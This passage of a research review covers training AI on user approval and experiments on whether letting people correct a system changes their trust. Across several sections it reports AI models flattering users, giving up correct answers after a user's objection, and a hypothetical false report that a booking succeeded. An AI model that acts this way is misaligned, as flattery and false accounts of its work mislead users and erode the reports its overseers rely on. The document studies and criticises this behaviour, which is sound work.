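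The researchers also tested whether a reward model trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness would give higher scores to disempowering answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, and the answers that the reward model scored highest were neither much more nor much less likely to be disempowering. A broader reward model therefore seems safer than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but this one did little to correct the problem. The result is approximate because the prompts were artificial and the software that classified the answers was inconsistent.

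The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. One possibility is that better models make fewer plain mistakes, so users have less to complain about and personal conversations make up more of the ratings. If so, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could become a riskier training signal as models improve, even if users' habits stay the same.

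### What AI companies were doing in 2026

Companies have drawn different conclusions about training on approval. Meta's team for AI characters avoided training directly on user signals, partly because of the praise at the end of chats, while Cursor expanded its use of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow themselves to train on rated conversations, but that doesn't show whether they use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal.

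Anthropic has also tried to reduce sycophancy without relying on ratings. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often Claude gave excessive validation or praise to people seeking advice. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude would push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

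Anthropic then looked for the situations in which Claude tended to give in and generated artificial conversations that recreated them for training. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* reports that this training halved sycophancy in relationship advice. With this approach, the developer decides what a good answer is instead of inferring it from what users liked. The developer must also judge when encouragement becomes flattery, which is especially difficult with spiritual beliefs.

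Sycophancy can also lead a model to accept a user's mistaken correction. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a test in which researchers objected to 15 models' correct answers about climate change. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that all 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then tried similar objections in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only ChatGPT gave way, when it stopped disputing a false claim after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist.

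These tests show that accepting a user's correction can make an answer worse. If the user then presses thumbs-up, a developer could mistake the exchange for a successful repair. The tests don't show that training on approval caused the models to accept the corrections.

### Remedies

**Giving approval less weight.** In Nadia's case, the honest answer scores higher whenever approval's weight is below 43%, but the safe limit differs from question to question. If the main reward gave the flattering answer 0.75 instead of 0.5, that answer would score higher once approval's weight exceeded about 11%. This is most likely with personal advice, where even a careful judge may struggle to tell encouragement from flattery. In Meta's experiment with predicted hearts, even the lower weight reduced helpfulness.

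A developer could instead set a minimum score on the main reward and use approval only to choose among the answers that meet it. With a minimum of 0.7, a flattering answer that scored 0.5 would be rejected however much people liked it, but one that scored 0.75 would still pass. Both remedies therefore depend on a main reward that gives flattering answers low scores.

A developer can keep thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings out of training and use them only to find faults, for example by watching for a sudden rise in complaints after an update. This removes the direct incentive to flatter, but approval can still shape the model if the developer uses it to choose which version to release.

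Suppose a developer builds two candidates for each release, and each has an equal chance of being one point more or one point less flattering than the current model. If users always prefer the more flattering candidate and the developer releases the one users prefer, flattery rises by half a point per release on average, or about five points over ten releases, even though no model was trained on ratings. Monitoring is safer if someone reads the answers when approval rises to find out why people liked them.

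A rating collected after a week or a month would catch some harm that an immediate one misses. By then, Nadia would know whether she had a market stall, and someone who had sent an angry message might regret it. *Who's in Charge?* recommends research into training on long-term outcomes. Programming tools already do a simple version of this by checking whether users keep the code they accepted, but most conversations leave no such record.

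Few people are likely to answer a follow-up question, so later ratings can easily have little effect on the average. Suppose 100 people give an average of 0.9 to a false claim that a booking succeeded, and 10 of them later rate it again, at 0. The average across all 110 ratings is still 0.82, well above the 0.5 that an honest report of the error might earn. To favour the honest report, the developer would have to train on the later ratings alone or give them much more weight. Even then, the people who reply may differ from those who don't, and people who still believe a false claim will still be satisfied with it.

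**Expert review.** Experts can check facts, look at actions that the user can't see and judge an answer by standards other than whether it pleases the user. OpenAI's testers noticed a problem that its measurements of users did not reveal. But their concern was vague, and the company overruled them. Reviewers are more useful if they have specific problems to look for, such as a model abandoning a correct answer, and if the company has agreed in advance that they can delay a launch. OpenAI has promised to let such concerns block a release.

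A small sample of conversations can easily miss harm that affects few users. If the harm occurs in 2% of conversations, an expert who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no examples, and one who reads 150 has a 5% chance. Experts who only chat with the model may never see the problem, because they don't write like the people it affects. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting conversations from the model's own training, especially any that software has flagged. Reviewers could also concentrate on highly rated conversations about health, relationships and money, where a thumbs-up is weaker evidence that the answer helped.

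## Whether the power to correct makes people trust a system

Some experiments support Google's claim that control makes people more likely to trust a system, but others don't, partly because researchers have measured different things and called them all trust.

### Four outcomes

Suppose Omar runs a bakery and has software that forecasts how many loaves he will sell. The forecast is close enough to be useful on 80% of days.

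| Outcome | How a researcher can measure it | Omar's case |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to use | Have people choose between the system and their own judgement | He bakes the number the software gives |
| Stated trust | Have people rate statements such as "The system performs reliably" | He slightly agrees |
| Perceived accuracy | Ask how often the system is right | He guesses 70% |
| Calibrated trust | Compare people's trust with the system's actual reliability | His guess is 10 points too low |

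These outcomes can vary independently. Omar may follow a forecast he distrusts because he thinks his own guesses are even worse. His willingness, stated trust and perceived accuracy could also all rise while his calibration got worse, for example if he came to believe that the software was right on 99% of days.

### Choosing a model you can change

People who see an algorithm make mistakes often stop using it, even if a person would make bigger ones. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) called this algorithm aversion. Most of their participants chose an algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. Those who had seen it make mistakes were much more likely to choose a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better than the human.

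Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether some control would change this. In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentile scores of 20 high school students on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. A student at the 60th percentile scored higher than about 60% of students. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

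People in three groups had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's before they began. The groups differed in how much those who chose the model could change its forecasts.

| Changes allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |

Participants made this choice before adjusting anything, so the result shows that the prospect of control attracts people, but not that they like exercising it. The choice also measures willingness to use the model rather than stated trust.

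The groups with some control made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses. Earlier research had found that people's adjustments often worsen an algorithm's forecasts, but here the benefit of more people using the model outweighed any damage.

An earlier manuscript of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by Dietvorst and colleagues contains four studies, one more than the published version. It describes a test in which 1,040 online participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Letting people make limited changes to the model's forecasts raised the share who chose it from 47% to between 75% and 77%. But greater willingness to use a good model doesn't guarantee better results. People who could change 10 forecasts as much as they liked were no more accurate overall than people who could change none. Some of those who used the model changed its forecasts a lot, and those who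 rejected it forecast especially badly.

*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, a working paper from Ostfalia University in Germany, replicated the main finding. People were significantly less averse to an algorithm when they could change its results, even by a few per cent. Letting them influence the algorithm's design instead had only a limited effect.

Editing a chatbot's answer changes the result immediately, whereas rating it for use in training a future model is closer to influencing the design. If the finding carries over to chatbots, being able to edit answers should make people more willing to use one than being able to rate them.

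### Why a small change was enough

In their second published study, Dietvorst and colleagues varied the size of the permitted change. They gave 816 online participants the same task with a smaller bonus.

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

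Being allowed to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles could hardly improve anyone's earnings. The bonus started at 50 cents and fell by 10 cents for each additional 5 percentiles of average error. The model's usual average error of 17.5 percentiles earned 20 cents. Someone who moved every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would reduce the error to about 15.5 and still earn 20 cents. Yet the option to adjust raised the share of people who chose the model by 21 percentage points.

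Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more of it. In an earlier manuscript, they suggest this may be because people tend to think algorithms are better at weighing information consistently, but humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. People may therefore dislike being stuck with a forecast that looks wrong. A right to intervene could ease that worry even if it is too limited to fix a serious mistake.

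The study doesn't test this explanation directly. The wording of the choice may also have helped. In the first study, people without control chose whether to use "only" the model's estimates, while those with control could adjust them "if need be". The second wording sounds like a safeguard however much adjustment was allowed.

The size of the allowance may still matter. With about 200 people in each group, the 3-point difference between the smallest and largest allowances has a margin of error of about 9 points. The researchers also didn't test changes smaller than 2 percentiles or larger than 10.

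A supplementary study suggests that the preference for control isn't specific to algorithms. People were also more willing to use a previous non-expert participant's forecasts if they could modify them.

### After people have used the model

People may like the idea of control and then lose interest once the model makes mistakes. The third published study tested this with 818 online participants, who each completed two rounds of 10 forecasts. In the first round, half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely.

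People who could change the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, but not significantly more confident that it had worked well. After everyone learned their average error, only the people who had been unable to change the forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident, although their forecasts had been at least as accurate as everyone else's.

For the second round, participants chose between the model alone, their own forecasts alone, and a version of the model they could adjust. The adjustable model was the most popular choice in every group. But 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round chose the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged. Being able to adjust the model at first seems to have made some people willing to use it without adjustments later.

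| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.5 |

Because people chose their own method, these differences may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. Still, limited control appears to be a good compromise in this task, since about as many people chose it as chose unlimited control, and it left less room for harmful changes.

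### Feedback to a content moderator

Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar measured trust more directly. In *When AI moderates online content* (2022), they report an online experiment in which 676 people saw a system classify posts that might contain hate speech or suicidal thoughts. They randomly assigned participants to 18 versions of the system, which differed in who moderated the posts (AI, humans or both), whether the system flagged them, and how open it was. The most open versions let participants give the algorithm feedback.

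Being able to give feedback raised users' trust by increasing their sense of agency, the feeling that their actions make a difference. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, participants who added their own words to the list an AI had selected for classifying posts trusted the AI as much as a human editor.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that feedback raised trust. The evidence that agency caused the increase is weaker, because the researchers assigned people to versions of the system, not to levels of agency. Something else about adding words, such as learning how the classifier worked, could have increased both agency and trust.

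People may reasonably disagree about which words suggest that a post is hateful. In that respect, adding a word is more like adjusting a forecast than removing a stranger's face from a photo album.

### Correcting a face detector

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, studied corrections of plain mistakes. They knew from research on human teams that people place more trust in a leader who considers their input, so they expected users to trust a system more if it improved after users corrected it.

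The researchers showed 153 online participants 90 images in three rounds of 30. They had drawn boxes around the human faces by hand and presented them as the work of an AI system. To control the number of mistakes, they left some faces unboxed and boxed some objects that weren't faces.

Everyone judged whether the system got each image right. Half the participants also corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from this between rounds. To make this believable, the researchers had them wait 45 seconds for each "update". The corrections had no effect on the system. For some participants its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, for some it fell from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%. Each participant saw 18 mistakes in total.

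The people who made corrections trusted the system less, and thought it was less accurate, than those who didn't. Generalised eta squared was 0.049 for trust and 0.035 for perceived accuracy. This is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers associated with whether they made corrections, so correcting accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. If trust scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who made corrections would trust the system less than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if correcting had no effect.

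The loss of trust did not depend on whether the system improved. People noticed the changes in accuracy, and those who saw it rise were more likely to think the system was using their corrections properly than those who saw it stay the same. But they still trusted the system less than people who had only judged the images.

In this experiment, the participants who made corrections were also told that the system would learn, so either factor could have caused the drop. Honeycutt and colleagues separated the two factors six years later.

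### Facts and matters of opinion

Honeycutt and colleagues reported three experiments in 2026. The first used the same face-detection task, with accuracy fixed at 80%. Some participants only judged the images, and others also corrected the boxes. Within each group, some believed the system was learning from them and others did not.

The other two experiments used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that most influenced each result. One group gave no feedback. Another corrected the subject and rated the relevance of the words. The third also chose a better list of words. The classifier was right 80% of the time in every round, and the researchers again only pretended to update it.

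| | Faces, 2020 | Faces, 2026 | Text, online workers | Text, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| Effect of more detailed correction on trust | Lower (0.049) | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect on perceived accuracy | Lower (0.035) | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Everyone's view of accuracy over the 2026 rounds | – | Fell (0.022) | Rose (0.166) | Rose (0.045) |

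The numbers in brackets are effect sizes on the same scale as before.

Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting a system reduces trust when there is a right answer, but not when the answer is partly a matter of opinion. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so correcting it feels like repairing a faulty product, whereas choosing the most relevant words feels more like teaching the system to match your judgement.

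This idea is plausible, but the experiments support it less strongly than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, correcting faces lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but neither effect was significant in the 2026 face experiment. The only significant effect of detailed correction was that people thought the system had changed for the worse (effect size 0.037).

The test for perceived accuracy fell just short of the usual threshold for significance and the test for perceived change only just passed it, so a slightly different sample could have reversed the two results. The results for trust don't rule out a real effect. If correcting reduced trust by as much as it did in 2020, an experiment with 107 people would still miss the effect about a third of the time. Two of the four groups also reused data from 2020, so this was not a fully independent test.

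The face and text tasks differed in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly. The text system explained its decisions by highlighting words, while the face detector gave no reasons. One group in the text experiments corrected the subject of each passage without choosing new words. Although the subject was a matter of fact, this group showed no significant loss of trust.

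A more direct test would use the same photos for both kinds of correction. Some people could fix boxes around faces and others could adjust the system's crop of each photo, with both tasks taking the same number of clicks. If only the first group lost trust, the difference between facts and opinions would be a much better explanation.

### Feedback combined with explanations

Another pair of experiments found that correcting obvious mistakes can raise trust. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues asked people to imagine sorting their boss's email. Participants reviewed 20 messages that a classifier had labelled as about hockey or baseball. Some saw the three words that had most influenced each decision. Some gave no feedback, others corrected or confirmed the label, and others named three words that the classifier should use.

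The first experiment, with 178 people in the analysis, used a weak classifier that got 15 of the 20 messages right. The second, with 180 people, used a stronger one that got 18 right. Participants never saw the effect of their feedback, but the researchers told them that the classifier would take it into account after the 20 messages.

| | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting labels | Raised trust | No clear effect on trust |
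| Naming words | Raised trust but lowered perceived accuracy | Lowered trust if the classifier gave no explanation |
| Seeing an explanation | Lowered trust | No clear effect on its own |

With the weak classifier, people who named words trusted the system more than people who gave no feedback, but considered it less accurate. An experiment that measured only trust or only perceived accuracy would have been misleading.

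The findings on label corrections are hard to reconcile with the 2026 account of facts and opinions. A message about hockey has a right label, and participants labelled 91% of the messages correctly when asked. Yet correcting these labels raised trust in the weak classifier.

The wording of the trust questions may explain part of the conflict. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the model to sort their boss's email, after telling them it was about to learn from their feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system "performs reliably", after people had seen it make mistakes in all three rounds. A person can expect a system to become trustworthy without thinking it is reliable now.

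But this can't be the whole explanation. Some participants in the 2020 face experiment saw accuracy rise to 90%, and correcting still lowered their trust.

### Attention, effort and choice

Honeycutt and colleagues suggested two reasons why correcting a system might reduce trust in it. People who fix mistakes may remember them better, and they may resent the work.

**Attention to errors.** If mistakes weigh more heavily in memory than correct outputs, people will underestimate the system:

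perceived accuracy = a / (a + k × (1 − a))

Here a is the actual accuracy and k is how many times as heavily a mistake weighs. Suppose correcting a mistake makes it count double. A system that is right 80% of the time would then seem right 67% of the time. One that is right 75% of the time would seem right 60% of the time, a drop of 15 points, and one that is right 90% of the time would seem right 82% of the time, a drop of 8. Correcting should therefore do less damage to people's opinion of a more accurate system.

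Smith-Renner and colleagues' results weakly support this. Naming words lowered perceived accuracy for the classifier that got 15 messages right, but not significantly for the one that got 18 right. The support is weak because participants named words for every message, so they did not spend extra time only on the mistakes. Neither team tested what participants remembered.

**Effort.** If the effort of giving feedback lowers trust, it should do so even when the outputs are already right. The strong classifier got 18 of 20 labels right, but people still had to name 60 words in total. Without explanations, they trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanations. With explanations, people had to name just as many words, but trust did not fall significantly. Effort alone therefore doesn't explain the loss. The work may have seemed more worthwhile when people could see which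 words the classifier was using.

Dietvorst and colleagues let people intervene, and many did so sparingly. Honeycutt and colleagues required people to correct every mistake they saw in 90 images. Whether correction was optional or required could explain much of the difference between their results, but two other experiments fit this explanation less well.

| Experiment | Did people have to correct? | Could they see the mistakes? | Result |
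|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first two studies | No, they chose before adjusting | No | More willing to use the model |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, third study | No, but many made adjustments | No, only their average error afterwards | More satisfied |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Less trust |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, correcting labels on the weak model | Yes | Yes | More trust |

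The third forecasting study shows that people can exercise control and still be satisfied, but they were not correcting anything they knew to be wrong. Someone who moves a forecast from the 60th percentile to the 65th feels that they have improved it, without finding out whether they have. Deleting a box around a lamp is different because the user has just seen the system mistake the lamp for a face.

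Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants also saw obvious mistakes and had to respond to every message, but confirming or changing a label took much less work than redrawing a box. They also had no second round that could disappoint them. Together, the experiments support at most the conclusion that control raises acceptance when it takes little work, and that its effect is less predictable when people have to make repeated corrections. None of these experiments compared optional with compulsory correction of the same mistakes, a gap that Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge.

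It is hard to tell from a product's own records whether being able to correct it makes people trust it more. Users who correct a photo app most often are likely to be those for whom it makes the most mistakes. If they trust it less than other users do, the reason may be the mistakes rather than the corrections. A company would need to give the correction tool to randomly chosen users, then ask people with and without it how much they trust the app. It would have to count everyone who was given the tool, including those who never used it, because leaving them out would bring back the same problem.

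### Whether higher trust is desirable

A loss of trust can be harmful. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators disabled automated alarms they distrusted, and accidents rose significantly. In their 2020 experiment, people who made corrections underestimated the system's accuracy, so at least some of their distrust was undeserved.

But a rise in trust can be just as mistaken. The forecasting studies had good results because the model forecast better than the people did. If people's own forecasts are off by 24.5 percentiles on average, as in the second round above, and allowing changes raises the share who use the model from 32% to 76%, a model that is off by more than 24.5 percentiles would make the average error larger, ignoring the changes people then make.

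| Model's average error | Average error when 32% use it | Average error when 76% use it |
|---|---|---|
| 18.2 | 22.5 | 19.7 |
| 30 | 26.3 | 28.7 |

The extra use reduces the average error by almost 3 percentiles with the better model and increases it by more than 2 with the worse one. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test a model that was worse than the participants, but their supplementary study suggests that control can also make people more willing to use a source with no special expertise.

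Some of the extra trust in Smith-Renner and colleagues' weak classifier was deserved. When the researchers applied each person's feedback to the model after the experiment, corrected labels raised its average accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6%, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. In this case, a correction tool would have produced both better data and more trust.

Nearly half of the people who gave no feedback still expected the classifier to do better on new messages, and 53% thought it would now correctly label a message it had got wrong. Some thought it would learn from its mistakes, although nobody had told it which labels were wrong.

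Explanations did more than feedback to make people's opinions of a classifier match its quality. When people gave reasons for their frustration ratings, 81% of those who saw the weak classifier's explanations described it as not good enough, compared with 26% of those who did not see them. For the strong classifier, 80% of those who saw explanations called it good enough, compared with 65% of the others. However, explanations did not significantly raise trust ratings for the strong classifier. Helping people recognise a bad system can still be more useful than improving their opinion of a system regardless of its quality.

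The aim, Molina said in comments published by Penn State, is to help users "calibrate their trust" to what the technology can do. An experiment can test this only if it varies or measures the system's accuracy and checks whether trust rises and falls with it, because a higher average trust score doesn't show that trust matches accuracy.

How much miscalibrated trust matters depends on how people act on it. Suppose Lena uses an AI system to summarise research papers. Checking a summary takes 5 minutes and catches any error, while an error she misses wastes an hour of her time later. Checking saves her time on average if more than about 8% of the summaries (5/60) contain an error.

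| Summaries with an error | What Lena believes | What she does | Average cost per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Checks | 5 minutes |
| 20% | 5% | Doesn't check | 12 minutes |
| 5% | 5% | Doesn't check | 3 minutes |
| 5% | 20% | Checks | 5 minutes |

Lena loses 7 minutes per summary when she trusts the system too much and 2 when she trusts it too little. The gap would be wider in medicine, where a missed error can do far more harm than wasting an hour. If a correction button makes Lena feel that the system is under control and she stops checking, she could end up worse off even though she likes the system more.

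Some people report this kind of trust even when a product requires them to review its work. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR to help researchers conduct systematic literature reviews, which gather and assess the published evidence on a question. It uses language models to draft research questions, search terms and a report. It stops at three points, where the researcher must approve the search strategy, select the papers and approve the final report.

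Sixty-three people, mostly software engineering researchers and students, used CoSLR for about 15 minutes. When asked how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking", 35% answered 4 or 5 on a five-point scale and 30% answered 1 or 2. With so few people, the margin of error on the 35% is about 12 percentage points. People who reported more trust in CoSLR also tended to expect it to save them more time, but the association was fairly weak.

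These answers don't show that anyone would skip a check. The question was about "additional" checking, which some participants may have understood as checking beyond the three required approvals. Islam and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of CoSLR's reports, so it is unknown whether 4 out of 5 was too much trust. The study also had no comparison group without approval steps, so it can't show whether those steps affected trust.

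Some evidence about behaviour comes from clinical staff who graded the side effects of immunotherapy. They could change any of the AI's labels, but many of them probably accepted labels that they should have questioned.

CoSLR users can pass each approval step with a single click, without reading the output. Where an error would do the most damage, Islam and colleagues suggest requiring users to do more, such as open a cited source or compare particular claims with the evidence. Almost 70% of their participants wanted more opportunities to intervene manually, so some users might welcome this. But Islam and colleagues also cite research by Buçinca and others in which features that forced people to think reduced over-reliance on AI and received lower ratings than easier interfaces. A company that chose the design its users preferred could therefore end up with the one that calibrates their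 trust less well.

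## Showing users what their correction changed

A product can help people judge how much to trust it by telling them accurately what each correction did. Participants in the face-detection experiments had to rely on the researchers to tell them whether their corrections had changed anything, and users of real products are often in the same position.

Suppose Ines forwards a €64 train ticket to her employer's expenses assistant, which files it under meals. With an €18 lunch that day, this puts her over the firm's €40 daily meal limit, so the assistant flags her claim. She changes the ticket's category to travel.

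### Six steps after a correction

| Step | What Ines sees | What she might wrongly infer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt | "Saved. Train ticket moved to Travel." | Her tap didn't register |
| Repair the output | The meals total drops from €82 to €18 and the warning disappears | The firm rejected her correction |
| State whom it affects and when | "From now on, your Northline purchases will go under Travel. Colleagues' claims won't change." | Everyone's train tickets are now filed correctly |
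| Keep the correction | The ticket is still under travel the next day, and her next ticket goes there too | The assistant can't learn, when in fact a nightly update overwrote her choice |
| Let her see and undo it | A settings page lists "Northline: Travel", with buttons to edit or delete it | A mistake caused by her own rule is a new fault |
| Report back | "Your rule filed 6 purchases last month. You changed 1." | The correction did nothing, or solved the problem completely |

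The first message should state what the user's correction changed, because a "thank you" alone can lead people to expect more than the company has promised, as it did in the eBay study.

The assistant has to correct everything that depended on the wrong category. If it has already sent the claim to Ines's manager, it also needs to send a corrected version. Microsoft lists delays before a correction takes effect among the common pitfalls of correction features.

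The third message follows the guideline on conveying consequences, but its accuracy depends on how the assistant works. If the correction creates a fixed rule for Northline, the rail company, "will go under Travel" is accurate. If it only adds one example to a shared classifier's training data, the assistant can honestly say only that the correction may help improve a later version. Google warns that much of a system's output is likely to stay the same after feedback, and that each further piece of feedback will probably have less effect than the last.

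Rules can also cause mistakes. If Ines buys a €7 sandwich on the train, the Northline rule files it under travel. She can limit the rule to tickets if she can see it. Otherwise, she will only correct the sandwich's category, and the assistant may replace the rule with "Northline: Meals" and misfile her next ticket. Google recommends letting people change or erase their earlier feedback and reset the system to its non-personalised version.

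Telling users what their correction changed matters because they can't easily judge from experience whether it worked. Suppose an assistant misfiles one in ten of Ines's train tickets, at random, and she corrects one of the mistakes. Even if her correction changed nothing, her next ticket would have a 90% chance of being filed correctly, and there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that her next five all were. She would need 22 correctly filed tickets in a row before the chance of such a run without any improvement fell below 10%.

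The report should also cover corrections that the company rejects. If company policy counts a ticket that includes breakfast as a meal, the assistant could reply, "We kept this under Meals because the fare includes breakfast." Ines may disagree, but she would know that the company had received her correction and which reason to dispute.

### What happens when input is ignored

Research on human teams suggests that asking for input and then disregarding it does harm. In a 1995 experiment with existing management teams, Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza separately tested the effects of whether members' input was considered and how much it influenced the decision. Both affected how fair members thought the process was and, partly through that, their commitment to the decision, attachment to the group and trust in its leader.

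The distinction between consideration and influence is useful for products because they can't act on every correction. If the distinction carries over to products, a company could reject a correction and still keep some of the user's trust, as long as it showed that it had considered the correction.

Honeycutt and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of decision procedures by van den Bos and others. People trusted a procedure more, and thought it fairer, when they could give input. Honeycutt and colleagues say that in both this study and the one on management teams, giving input that was then ignored lowered trust.

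Honeycutt and colleagues cite studies led by Stumpf and Kulesza in which people who couldn't see how their feedback had changed a model became frustrated and unsure what to do next. Some of the frustration may come from expecting large changes sooner than the model can make them. Honeycutt and colleagues add, citing Stumpf's study, that people who feel their feedback has had no meaningful effect can end up more frustrated than if they had never been able to give any. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats a principle from Kulesza and colleagues that systems should always honour feedback, because users whose feedback is disregarded may stop interacting.

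Telling people that a system is learning may not be enough to make them trust it more or think it more accurate. In the 2026 face-detection experiment, participants who were told that the system was updating from their responses mostly believed it, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 7 for the statement that the system used their feedback correctly. But they didn't trust the system significantly more than the other participants did, or think it significantly more accurate. The system's accuracy never changed, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a real improvement.

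### Reports that disappear

Social media users often can't see the results of their feedback. In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged a post, which means reporting it to the platform as inappropriate. A flag usually concerns someone else's post, whereas Ines was correcting the assistant's own output, but in both cases the user asks a company to fix something and may never learn what it did.

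At the time, YouTube thanked people for a flag in a brief pop-up and didn't tell them the outcome. Facebook typically told people it would notify them of its decision, and it had a page where they could check the status of earlier flags. One interviewee disliked having to visit a separate page and wanted an ordinary notification that linked to the update.

Without an answer, people guessed what had happened. Three interviewees no longer saw a post in their own feeds and assumed the platform had removed it. Another suspected that Twitter automatically blocked any account she flagged, which would hide its posts from her whether or not Twitter had taken any other action. For Ines, the equivalent would be a ticket vanishing from her claim, leaving her unsure whether the firm had paid, moved or deleted it.

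Interviewees were particularly frustrated when platforms broke promises. Two said a platform had told them it would remove a post, but the post was still there about a week later. Some kept checking on flagged posts themselves. Those whose flags had gone unanswered said they were less likely to flag posts in future, and one had begun to "pick and choose" what to report because so many flags seemed to be ignored.

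This can distort the data as well as reduce it. One woman did not flag a post that she believed falsely accused a sexual assault victim of lying, because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. If many people do this, the data will have another form of selection bias, because flags will show what users think the company will remove rather than everything they object to. A platform that then treats the lack of flags as approval will repeat its own earlier decisions.

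Another interviewee "liked" offensive posts, hoping they would go viral, attract more flags and force the platform to review them sooner. A recommender that counted those likes as interest would learn the opposite of what he meant.

When Zhang and colleagues asked how platforms could be more open, people described something like parcel tracking, with an immediate confirmation, updates on the current stage of the review and a final decision. One person also wanted to know which stages involved automated decisions and which involved people.

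The interviews show how silence can discourage people from flagging, but not how often it does. Everyone in the sample had flagged something within the past month, so people who had given up completely were missing. The researchers also prioritised members of marginalised groups, who may see more abuse and have more reason to report it. Many interviewees still valued flagging despite their disappointment, and several called it a right. People don't always stop flagging when they are ignored, especially when they have no other way to ask for a post's removal.

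### Controls that do nothing

A control with no effect should make people less satisfied only if they notice that it has no effect. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) used an interview study and an online study to examine how people react to feed settings whose effects are hard to check. The settings acted as placebos, in that participants were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, whether or not the controls worked.

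One control was a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts in a Twitter feed were. The placebo version put posts in random order. When a feed didn't match people's expectations, they often took responsibility for the mismatch, even if the control worked at random. In everyday use, however, existing social media controls had little effect on satisfaction, and people often relied on their own methods, such as scrolling quickly past things they didn't want.

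In a larger experiment, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker placebo effect. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* analysed the responses of 762 people from a random sample of US households. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with either a working popularity slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. Some of those without a control saw the posts in random order.

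In the 2018 research, the placebo slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points, between the working slider and a randomly ordered feed with no control.

The experiment also tested four explanations for why a placebo might work.

| Possible explanation | What it predicts | Result in the main experiment |
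|---|---|---|
| People expect the control to improve the feed | People who use either slider feel more in control and therefore more satisfied | Supported, but the effect was small |
| Clicking is satisfying in itself | People who use the swap button are more satisfied | Not supported |
| People value having the option | People are more satisfied even if they don't use the slider | Not supported |
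| Random order makes a feed more varied | A shuffled feed is more satisfying even without a control | Not supported |

Using the placebo slider raised the estimated chance that someone would feel in control from 8% to 12%. Only 28% of the people who had it used it, which helps explain why the average effect was so small. But low use can't be the whole explanation. Hsu and colleagues also analysed 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds. They used the working slider in 64% of the sessions that offered it, but it did not raise average satisfaction.

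The evidence for the first explanation is weaker than it would be from a randomized experiment, because people chose whether to use a slider. The researchers adjusted for differences such as familiarity with social media, but people who used the slider may have differed in other ways.

The placebo slider in the 2018 study may also have been useful. People saw ten posts at a time, so moving the slider showed them posts they wouldn't otherwise have seen. In the later study, people could get more posts by scrolling. If this explains the difference between the studies' results, some of the original effect came from a real benefit.

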